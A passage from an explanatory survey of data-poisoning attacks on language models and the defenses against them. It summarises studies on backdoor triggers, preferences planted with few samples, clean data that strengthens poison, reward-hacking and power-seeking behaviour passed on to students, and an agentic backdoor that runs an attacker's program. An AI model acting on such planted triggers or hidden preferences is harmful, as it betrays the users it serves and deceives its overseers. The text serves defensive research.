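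In a test with 160,000 pairs, the researchers flipped the 30% of votes with the largest effect. The resulting model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data by 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with the softer defense and 0.018 with the stricter one. Against an attack that aimed at a particular model, the stricter defense reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with the same training without trimming.

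The defense discards the pairs whose two answers differ most, including clean ones. When the attacker flipped less than about 20% of the votes, losing this clean data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also fails if the defender underestimates $K$, and the proofs don't cover full-scale language models.

### Ten attackers among a hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters compare two acceptable answers, X and Y. Seventy honestly prefer X and 20 prefer Y. The other 10 are attackers who all vote for Y, so X wins 70 to 30.

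A defender who treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of poisoning removes 30 raters, 20 of whom are honest. This filter does more damage than the attack, even though its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is only 22%. Among honest raters, support for X is 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. The attackers reduce it to 70%, an error of 7.8 points, while the filter raises it to 100%, an error of 22.2 points. When votes are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so training keeps pushing the model toward X until the developer stops it.

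A defender who knows only that there are at most 10 attackers can't tell which way they voted. If they voted for X instead, the honest result would be 60 to 30, or 66.7% for X. The table shows how four estimates perform in each case.

| Method | Estimated support for X | Error if attackers voted for Y | Error if attackers voted for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every vote | 70% | 7.8 points | 3.3 points |
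| Remove dissenters, or take the median | 100% | 22.2 points | 33.3 points |
| Trimmed mean (drop 10 votes from each side) | 75% | 2.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Midpoint of 66.7% and 77.8% | 72.2% | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |

The trimmed mean does well when the attackers side with the minority and badly when they side with the majority. The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose $N$ people each submit a vector of length at most $\Delta$, and an unknown $f$ of them are attackers. The same submissions can be consistent with two different groups of honest people, whose averages are $2f\Delta/(N-f)$ apart. Any method gives the same answer in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least

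$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

If a vote for X counts as +1 and a vote for Y as −1, this error is 10/90, or about 0.11. The scale is 2 units long, so the error equals 5.6 percentage points.

Recruiting 1,000 raters wouldn't help if 100 of them were attackers. More data weakened the attack in Yin and colleagues' analysis, but the honest workers' data all came from the same distribution. Raters who honestly disagree still disagree after answering a thousand questions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure if most participants are honest, their data come from the same distribution and each supplies enough data. They consider these conditions unrealistic for large language models.

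In one of the paper's examples, one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, so the squared error can't be guaranteed to stay below a million. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the paper assumes the vectors may be a million units long. A squared error of a million is an error of 1,000 units, a thousandth of that length.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show how the limit depends on honest disagreement. They assume that the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and the honest average $\bar g$ is at most

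$$G^2+B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$$

$G$ measures disagreement that remains even at the best compromise, where $\bar g$ is zero, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. If $f$ of $n$ workers are bad, robust training is possible only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then, for a large class of problems, the worst-case error is at least

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,(n-2f-B^2f)}$$

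where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves. When $B$ = 0, the honest workers need only a majority. When $B$ = 2, training can fail once a sixth of the workers are bad, and with 10 bad workers out of 100, the minimum error is twice as large as for $B$ = 0. Doubling $G$ makes it four times as large. The researchers also found a training method whose error matches this limit apart from constant factors, so a cleverer aggregation rule can't do much better in the worst case.

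If each rater's votes are treated as one worker's data, the 20 honest dissenters are part of $G$, and the attackers can hide among them. According to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), small changes within the normal spread of honest updates can add up over many rounds of training. As a partial remedy, it describes averaging updates in small groups before aggregating them, so that honest differences partly cancel out. Other methods assume that the differences are small to begin with. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) includes a filter that removes participants with unusual losses, on the assumption that honest participants have similar losses. That would be a poor assumption for raters who disagree about politics.

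### Substitutes for a correct label

A developer can write a specification of how the model should behave and judge answers by it instead of by majority opinion. If the specification requires answers about an election to describe both parties' positions, an answer that praises only one party breaks the rule, however many raters prefer it. The developer can also test raters on comparisons that the specification clearly decides. If the specification calls for a particular balance between X and Y, the developer doesn't need to work out whether honest support for X is 67% or 78%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' limit then no longer applies, because it concerns estimating an unknown honest average.

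This works only as far as the wording is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal the difference. Finding it takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters. A specification also can't stop an attacker from choosing among the answers it permits. Thousands of permitted choices can add up to a preference the developer didn't intend, so the developer has to check the overall balance as well as the individual votes.

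Trusted raters can provide an estimate that the attacker hasn't influenced. But in the example, an estimate from 50 trusted raters would have a standard error of about 6 points, nearly as large as the attack's effect of 7.8 points. With 400 raters, it would be about 2 points. The trusted group also needs to resemble the people whose preferences the developer wants to represent. If 90% of the developer's staff favored X, an honest crowd at 78% would look like an attack. Choosing raters for their consistency can introduce a similar bias, as happened with the harm ratings.

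Knowing who cast each vote solves a different problem, that the 10 attackers might be one person with 10 accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If the developer verifies identities, each attacker gets only one rater's influence, and once an attacker is exposed, the developer can delete everything they contributed.

Knowing raters' identities also lets the developer model each rater separately. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that a single rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone else. The paper proposes fitting a reward model for each rater and taking the median of the parameters, with allowance for uncertainty. Under additional assumptions about the available choices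 and the data, raters then have little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best one as the number of raters and votes grows.

They also prove that without these assumptions, a method that gives raters no reason at all to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction among $k$ raters. This follows from a voting theorem under which any such method must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

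Finally, a defender can look for coordinated votes instead of unusual ones. *RobustFSM* (2025), a study of distributed selection problems, warns that in highly targeted attacks the bad participants' submissions should be more alike than the honest ones. A filter that keeps the most similar participants could then keep the attackers. Suppose two honest raters who prefer Y have a 60% chance of agreeing on any other question, independently of the rest. The chance that they agree on all of 50 such questions is less than one in a hundred billion, so 10 accounts with identical votes would be easy to spot. This check does not flag the honest dissenters, because they share an opinion about Y but differ on other questions.

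Attackers can evade this check by voting naturally except on the few questions they care about. If they coordinate on only five questions, about 15 of the 190 pairs among the 20 honest dissenters would also agree on all five by chance. Honest raters' votes can also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may push raters' judgments in the same direction, so a defender should compare suspects with others who worked under the same conditions.

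If a contractor secretly selected raters for their politics, as in the earlier example, the raters would pass the identity and coordination checks because they are real people who vote independently. Comparing their ratings with those of trusted raters could reveal that the group's average is skewed, but the developer would need the recruitment records to find out why.

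## Whether a small or diluted share of poison is harmless

Assumption 4 is that poison is a minority of the training data and that adding clean data weakens it. A developer who trusted this would worry little about a few hundred bad documents among many millions. Whether the assumption is safe depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. For some attacks, the amount of clean data hardly matters, and in some experiments, adding clean data made the poison more effective.

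### The number of poisoned samples and their share

Larger models are trained on more text, which makes them harder to poison if an attack needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which it needs by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

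The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended on the number of poisoned samples, and adding 1,000 or 100,000 clean samples made little difference.

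Other behaviors seem to depend on the share of poisoned data. In Phantom Transfer, doubling both the poisoned and the clean answers did not change the effect. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which the trait almost disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad samples in fine-tuning sets of 6,000. GPT-4o became generally misaligned when 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the computer programs, were bad. Because the size of the set never changed, the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of bad samples matters. But 25% is 1,500 samples, six times as many as the gibberish attack needed. At 5%, the model's answers showed no misalignment, but its "toxic persona" feature was already more active, so a share with no visible effect may still have changed the model.

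For damage to a model's general quality, there is a rough formula. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with clean ones. The poisoned models were worse at predicting clean text by a relative amount of about

$$\Delta\approx C\,e^{a}$$

where $e$ is the poison fraction and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. They proved that smooth models of training generally give $a$ = 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Their experiments gave exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. In a simplified model where rare samples carry much of the information, the exponent can be as low as 0.5, and then a tenth of the poison still does about a third of the damage. So even when the share decides, dilution may help less than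 a defender expects.

### Why a trigger and a general preference scale differently

A trigger phrase appears almost only in the poisoned samples, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it from them. But the training data contains plenty of other text about politicians, which can weaken a poisoned preference for a well-known one.

A counting argument makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model gives an answer as often as the relevant training samples do. There are $n_p$ poisoned samples, which always give the attacker's answer, and $n_c$ clean samples on the same question, which give it with frequency $p$. The model then gives the attacker's answer with frequency

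$$\frac{n_p+p\,n_c}{n_p+n_c}$$

For a trigger, $n_c$ is 0, so the result is 100% however large the rest of the dataset is. For a question about the best president, suppose 5% of relevant clean samples already give the attacker's answer. With 250 poisoned samples, the model gives that answer 24% of the time if there are 1,000 relevant clean samples, and 5.2% of the time if there are 100,000.

The formula counts only clean samples relevant to the same question. If an obscure company appears in ten clean documents, 250 poisoned ones would make up 96% of the training documents about it. An attack that promotes such a company might therefore need only a fixed number of documents, as a backdoor does, even though the attack has no trigger.

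Real models generalize between questions, so the formula is only a guide, but an experiment by Clarke and colleagues fits it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 samples of risky financial advice. In a general test, 19–25% of its answers were then misaligned, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Adding 30,000 ordinary instruction samples lowered the rate to 3–6%. They then repeated the experiment, but attached to the bad advice a system prompt telling the model to be malicious. With the same clean data added, 49–54% of the model's answers were misaligned under that prompt, and 3–5% without it.

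A meaningless tag also triggered misaligned answers, so the effect can't depend only on the model obeying the malicious prompt. With 6,000 poisoned samples and the same clean data, 39–44% of answers were misaligned when the tag was present and at most 3.6% when it wasn't. Dilution removed the misalignment that appeared without a trigger but not the misalignment that appeared with one.

It is still unclear how many poisoned pretraining documents it would take to give a model a political preference that is always active. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors require more data.

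### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Clean data can leave a backdoor in place, and it can even help create one. Clarke and colleagues use *homeopathic learning* to describe cases where poisoned samples have little effect by themselves but create a backdoor once someone adds clean samples of the same kind.

Their main experiment uses number lists, as in subliminal learning. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. A student trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The student now answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

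The extra training steps don't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

Three other experiments gave similar results:

| Poisoned samples | Trigger | Behavior measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists by a model told to answer in German | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
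| Outdated bird names | The name Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading rule | A system prompt that asks the model only to pass the grading | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0–4, labeled "7" | A white patch in the corner | Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

All the percentages are for inputs with the trigger. The bird-name figures are for Qwen3-8B, with 600 poisoned samples and 20,000 clean ones. The researchers found that the language model judging these answers was lenient, so the exact rates may be too high. In the digit experiment, which used a small image classifier, the clean data were 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. When the researchers instead added 9,000 more of the other digits, the rate fell to 6.2%.

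The cheating experiment involves *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the rule for grading its work without doing the work properly. Every training set contained 970 samples, so adding clean samples meant removing poisoned ones. With 970 poisoned samples, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned under the trigger prompt, not far above the original model's 4.3%. With 194 poisoned samples and 776 clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate for this diluted mix was only 4.5%, so a test without the trigger would have missed the change.

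The German experiment had a similar peak. In sets of 30,000 lists, the student answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when all were clean or all were poisoned.

Whether a small share of poison affects a model depends on three conditions. First, some feature has to distinguish the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Removing the names from every prompt eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. Second, the clean data have to resemble the poison. General instruction data had no effect in the German and bird-name experiments, although in the cheating experiment some of it raised the rate to almost 10%. Third, there has to be enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones to affect Qwen3-8B.

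### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on *ridge regression*, which fits weights to data while penalizing large ones. Each poisoned sample has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Either could account for the trait, because the two always occur together in the poisoned data.

Suppose the task feature has size 1 and the trigger feature has size 0.3, since a name is a small part of a prompt. The trait has the value 1 in poisoned samples and 0 in clean ones. With $r$ clean samples for every poisoned one, training looks for the weights that minimize

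$$\big(1-w_{\text{task}}-0.3\,w_{\text{trig}}\big)^2+r\,w_{\text{task}}^2+0.01\,\big(w_{\text{task}}^2+w_{\text{trig}}^2\big)$$

The first term is the error on a poisoned sample. The second is the error on the clean samples, which contain the task but not the trigger. The third is the penalty, set here to 0.01 per poisoned sample, which keeps the model close to its original state.

With poison alone, $r$ is 0. The larger feature can explain the trait with a smaller weight, so the penalty favors it, and the solution is $w_{\text{task}}$ = 0.91 and $w_{\text{trig}}$ = 0.27. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no list of numbers, so the model's response is 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08, and the model shows almost none of the trait.

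Clean samples change this because they show that the task occurs without the trait. The weight on the task has to fall, and the trigger has to account for the trait instead. Its effect is

$$0.3\,w_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+\frac19+\frac{1/9}{0.01+r}}$$

The effect is 0.47 with one clean sample for every ten poisoned ones, rises to 0.82 with equal numbers, and approaches 0.90 with ample clean data. Unrelated clean data would leave the effect at 0.08 because it wouldn't contain the task feature.

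Measurements inside the models agree with this account. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, internal activity shifted slightly, by a similar amount for prompts with and without the name Michael. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift for prompts with Michael was about three times as large and mostly in the same direction as the shift caused by an instruction to speak German.

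The regression doesn't fully explain the effect. Google's Gemma-3-4b learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, which the formula predicts is impossible. The effect also depended on the training algorithm, since Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent on small batches instead of the usual adaptive method.

Another experiment is closer to an attack on values. The teacher was a model trained to seek power when the user was called Michael and to behave normally otherwise, and it again wrote only lists of numbers. A student trained on about 4,700 of its lists for Michael and 95,000 of its other lists gave Michael misaligned answers 70% of the time at the peak during training. For a student trained on 100,000 lists for Michael and no others, the peak was 6.4%. The effect was much weaker when the original model, rather than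 the teacher, wrote the other lists.

A developer who tests a suspect batch by training a trial model on that batch alone could therefore approve data that become harmful in the final mixture. The trial has to include the other data, and the test prompts have to contain the trigger, which the developer may not know. Dilution shouldn't help an always-active preference in this way, since the effect disappeared without a distinguishing feature. But the attacker doesn't have to add such a feature, because a contractor's standard template or a subject that only one source covers could serve as one, as Michael did. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing such features before mixing data from several sources, but they haven't tested this.

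### Clean training after the poison

Even if poison gets into pretraining, the later fine-tuning and preference training use smaller and better-checked datasets. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether those stages remove the poison's effects. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned and preference-trained the models on clean data.

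Three of four attacks survived clean training. After a trigger, models still wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, or repeated private instructions from earlier in the conversation. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth attack, which was meant to make models obey harmful requests, failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because clean training removed it.

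The remaining attack had no trigger. Its poisoned conversations favored one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or stated false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. After clean training, the poisoned models still favored the attacker's choice more often than clean models did. This attack is the closest of the four to a value-shifting attack. But the researchers tested it with new wordings of the same comparisons, so a model that preferred HP in those questions might not have favored HP in other contexts. They also lowered the poison fraction only for the gibberish attack, so the results don't show how little poisoned data is enough to create a lasting product preference.

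Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended this to agents, models that carry out actions on a computer. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into assistants that write terminal commands. The poison trained the models to download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic".

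The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of such requests. In a single try, the rate was 50.9%, compared with 10.9% and 0.7% for the two smaller models. The three clean stages hardly weakened the attack on the largest model, whose 32-try rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. On ordinary terminal tasks, the poisoned models never produced the command and were about as capable as clean models.

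A second trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked much less well, succeeding on 10.5% of requests within 32 tries and 1.8% in one try. If every try had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of requests would have succeeded at least once, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain requests or training runs. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, this trigger's 32-try rate was 1.4% in a single training run. In Souly and colleagues' much larger models, 250 documents were enough for the gibberish attack. So the number of documents an attack needs appears to depend on the behavior, even when there is a trigger.

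Both studies show that planted behaviors can survive clean training, but they are weaker evidence that planted values would. Clean training data rarely contain the attacker's trigger, so training on them is unlikely to correct what the model does after seeing it. But the data contain thousands of examples of how to treat users, handle controversial subjects and weigh harms, and these work directly against a planted value. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviors that involve more than a memorized string would last as well.

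*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on general dispositions. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems. For some models, the documents described AIs that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and for others, AIs that behaved badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to avoid being shut down.

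| Added documents | Bad choices after pretraining | Bad choices on new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AIs that behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

The good disposition remained after all the models went through the same clean fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The bad disposition did not last, and the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the model without added documents, possibly because clean training can correct a behavior more easily once the model represents it clearly. Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents did cause a lasting increase in bad choices.

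This shows that pretraining data can give a model a lasting general tendency, which matters more for values than a surviving trigger does. It doesn't show that a little poison is enough, because one percent of this dataset was roughly 7.5 million documents, 30,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. The researchers wrote thousands of these documents for each scenario used for the first column.

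### What voting can guarantee about open-ended answers

A voting certificate holds however the poison works, but it applies only when models choose from a fixed list of answers, whereas chatbots write free text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended it to text by having the models vote on each token in turn.

Every vote after the first depends on the tokens already chosen. If an attacker changes the second token, the models vote on the third in a different context, and the original count no longer applies. A passage is therefore safe against only as many altered samples as its least secure vote. If the votes for five successive tokens are safe against 9, 7, 8, 3 and 6 altered samples, the passage is safe against 3.

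Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means that an attacker can't change any token. *Validity* means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text, although the answer may change in other ways. They divided a preference dataset into 20 parts and trained a copy of a small model, OLMo-1B, on each. With ordinary voting among the copies, the stability guarantee covered an average of 6.1 tokens at the start of an answer when the attacker altered one sample, and half a token when the attacker altered nine. For validity, the averages were 20.8 and 9.2 tokens, respectively.

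The guarantee was much stronger when the model only had to choose the right software tool for a request. With 50,000 training samples split into 500 parts, the typical choice was safe against almost 250 altered samples, or 0.5% of the data. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time. Running all the models on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

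Voting can also help beyond what it guarantees. The researchers used POISONBENCH's content-injection attack on 10% of a preference dataset. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against single models and in less than 6% against groups of 20. This may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned samples, which an attacker could make up for by adding more.

To defend against an attack on values, a developer could use such a certificate for questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of two candidates the model prefers. If 400 of 500 models answer "neither" and 60 name the attacker's candidate, an attacker would have to add or delete at least about 170 samples to change the result. The developer could certify many such questions this way.

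Such a guarantee would be much weaker for an essay on tax policy. Validity rules out particular sentences, but a model can favor a candidate in more sentences than anyone could list in advance, through the examples it picks, the objections it leaves out or a slightly warmer tone. Stability would rule out every change, but only in the first few words, and most essays don't discuss a candidate that early.

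The guarantee also ends once the attacker has enough samples. With 500 parts, it covers at most 250 poisoned samples, and 1% of a 50,000-sample dataset is 500. It also doesn't cover data from earlier stages of training. All the models in these experiments began as copies of one pretrained model. If that model had already acquired a preference, every copy would start with it, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

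## Detecting a value shift in the whole dataset or the trained model

Several defenses from 2025 and 2026 look for a shift in a whole dataset, where many faint signals can add up, or in the model trained on it, rather than judging training samples one at a time. Each keeps part of an older method but requires the defender to have something new, such as several independent data suppliers or a copy of the model from before training. Other measures control who can supply or change the data, whatever the data contain.

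### Searching for the prompt behind a dataset

A defender usually doesn't know what an attacker favors. SALVE, the method Hu and colleagues used to find animal preferences in lists of numbers, searches for the ordinary-language prompt that best explains the data. Suppose someone told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The same instruction should make the original model more likely to write those exact lists.

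The model's parameters $\theta_0$ stay fixed, and the search looks for the system prompt $s$ with the lowest average loss on the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\big]$$

Fine-tuning minimizes the same loss by changing the parameters. If the teacher's real prompt was $s^*$, the expected loss of any other prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathcal{L}(s^*)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

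The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution fits data from another. It is never negative, so no prompt can give a lower average loss than the real one. For example, if the teacher writes "7" 60% of the time and "3" 40% of the time, the average loss is 0.673 under a prompt that gives those frequencies and 0.693 under a prompt that makes both digits equally likely.

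Hu and colleagues also prove that the real prompt is the only minimum, with probability 1, if the model was trained from random weights for a finite number of steps. The proof assumes that the weights are exact real numbers, that the defender has the same model that wrote the data, that nobody filtered the answers, and that there are enough data to measure the expected loss exactly. Their own tests break some of these conditions, since they removed badly formatted answers. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the prompt among the enormous number of possible ones.

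SALVE searches for it approximately, in three steps:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and train only those on the dataset. This "soft prompt" doesn't have to correspond to any words.
2. Keep the trained vectors in place and ask the model to repeat its system prompt.
3. Build a readable prompt one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, sample 16 continuations for each of the four best partial prompts, measure their loss on 256 training samples, and keep the best four.

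The researchers ran this five times for each of four animals. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the teacher's animal. One prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The average loss was 0.516 with the model's default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the real ones, so SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap.

Seven methods that search for the words more directly never named the animal. One of them reached a loss of 0.452 with gibberish, so a prompt can fit the data fairly well without being useful to the defender. An older method called LARGO, which also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. Most of SALVE's success therefore seems to come from having the model verbalize the soft prompt, and little from the sentence-by-sentence search.

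The test on real preference data is closer to a practical attack. It used the subsets mentioned earlier that made models sycophantic or misaligned. Each subset contained the 25,000 pairs, out of 740,000, that best matched a hidden instruction. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times with each of five models, using the loss from direct preference optimization. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change behavior. For almost all the models, at least one of the three prompts usually led to a correct guess. Prompts recovered from randomly selected pairs almost never did.

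The recovered prompts also contained invented details. One included a promise to only compliment the user, followed by a statement about being "very judgmental about carbs". A defender who didn't know the hidden instruction would have to decide which part to investigate.

Like the older filter, SALVE uses loss to detect poison. The older filter looked for individual samples with high loss, while SALVE measures how well one description explains all the samples together. SALVE also assumes that a short prompt can describe what a model learns from the data. Hu and colleagues warn that a prompt may capture only the most prominent effect. SALVE recovered traits from mixtures with unrelated data, but heavy dilution should make this harder. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, the 256 samples used for scoring would contain only about two or three poisoned ones.

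### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes another way to examine a dataset before training on it. Goodfire, which sells the method as part of a product, runs each pair of answers through the model and records which internal concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Training should strengthen the concepts that the preferred answers share. This resembles activation clustering, but that method needed a network trained on the suspect data. Goodfire uses the model from before that training, so it has to assume that the model already represents the relevant concept.

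Goodfire tested the method on a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, and the method's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. Goodfire also found a group of pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request because the request was framed as fiction. After training on the full dataset, the model complied with such requests too.

Another finding shows how an average can hide a shift. Goodfire expected the data to make the model more sycophantic, but the usual tests showed almost no change. The trained model had become more flattering only when users presented nonsensical ideas about physics. Similarly, a developer who tests political neutrality with one overall score could miss a preference that appears on a single subject.

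To test the method, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in the preferred answers, which made the trained model bring up goblins in about half of its responses. The method found the cause, and changing the data or the training reduced the effect. But goblins are easy to see in the text, so this test doesn't show that the method would find a preference that no sample mentions, like the one for Reagan. The available fixes also only partly removed the flattery about physics and the invented web links.

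### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

Developers often have one teacher model write several datasets, for example on programming, mathematics and summarizing news. If the teacher has a hidden trait, each dataset should push a student model toward it by a similar amount. The push toward any particular skill should vary, because the datasets teach different skills. STIFLE, a method by Egan and colleagues, uses this difference to find a hidden trait without anyone having to specify it in advance.

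The defender trains a separate copy of one base model on each of $m$ datasets and records the change in its parameters, $\Delta_j$. The average change and the variation around it are

$$\bar\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Delta_j,\qquad S=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top$$

and the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

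Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ in effect divides the average change in each direction by that change's variance across datasets. Suppose four datasets move the student 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units toward a trait, and 2, 8, 8 and 2 units toward a skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average update points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

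The method depends on three assumptions:

1. Every update contains the trait, with the same sign, and the trait's size varies much less from dataset to dataset than that of any skill.
2. The size of the trait in an update isn't correlated with the size of any skill.
3. The datasets are varied enough that effects specific to one task cancel out in the average.

Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by its squared average, which is 0.01 for the trait in the example and 0.36 for the skill. They prove that the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

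$$\left(\frac{\text{inconsistency of the trait}}{\text{inconsistency of the most consistent skill}}\right)^2$$

plus a small error that depends on how closely the second and third assumptions hold. In the example, this is less than 0.1%.

Like spectral signatures, STIFLE looks for a direction that poisoned data have in common. But because it assumes that all the datasets carry the trait, it looks for a direction in which the data vary very little, rather than the one in which they vary most.

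The tests covered only animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a small LoRA adapter. A teacher told to love an animal wrote datasets for ten tasks, including number lists, sequences of names, programs and news summaries. For each task, the researchers estimated the preference's direction from the other nine and removed part of it from the student's update. This could eliminate the preference without harming the student's performance, although they didn't measure performance on the programming task.

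The defender can find out what an unknown direction means by exaggerating the same edit. When the edit was about five to eight times as strong as needed to exactly cancel the component, the model brought up the animal even when asked for the capital of France. Weaker exaggeration already made the model much worse at its task, and stronger exaggeration made it write nonsense.

STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. A harmless habit that the teacher shows in every dataset, such as a way of formatting answers, could be the most consistent part of the updates. The defender therefore has to interpret the result before removing anything.

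Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that fails the first assumption is less worrying, because students wouldn't inherit it reliably. This is less reassuring if an attacker poisons only one dataset. If one of ten updates contains the trait at size 1 and the other nine don't, the average is 0.1, the variance is 0.09 and the inconsistency is 9. STIFLE would suppress the trait as if it were an unusually variable skill. Egan and colleagues also leave conditional traits, such as backdoors, to future work.

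### Agreement between independent suppliers

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption. They consider a developer who buys datasets for the same task from several suppliers. The skill the developer is paying for should appear in most of the datasets, while each supplier's mistakes or poison should be different. The developer therefore keeps what the datasets have in common.

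A new version of voting over separate partitions puts each supplier's data in its own partition. The developer trains one teacher model on each partition, has the teachers jointly write new answers to all the requests, and trains a fresh student model on those answers. A supplier who poisons every sample they provide still controls only one teacher, whereas in Levine and Feizi's version, an attacker who supplied thousands of samples could reach many partitions.

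The teachers write each answer one token at a time. The simplest rule gives each possible next token $v$ the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

$$s_{\min}(v\mid c)=\min_i\,\pi_i(v\mid c)$$

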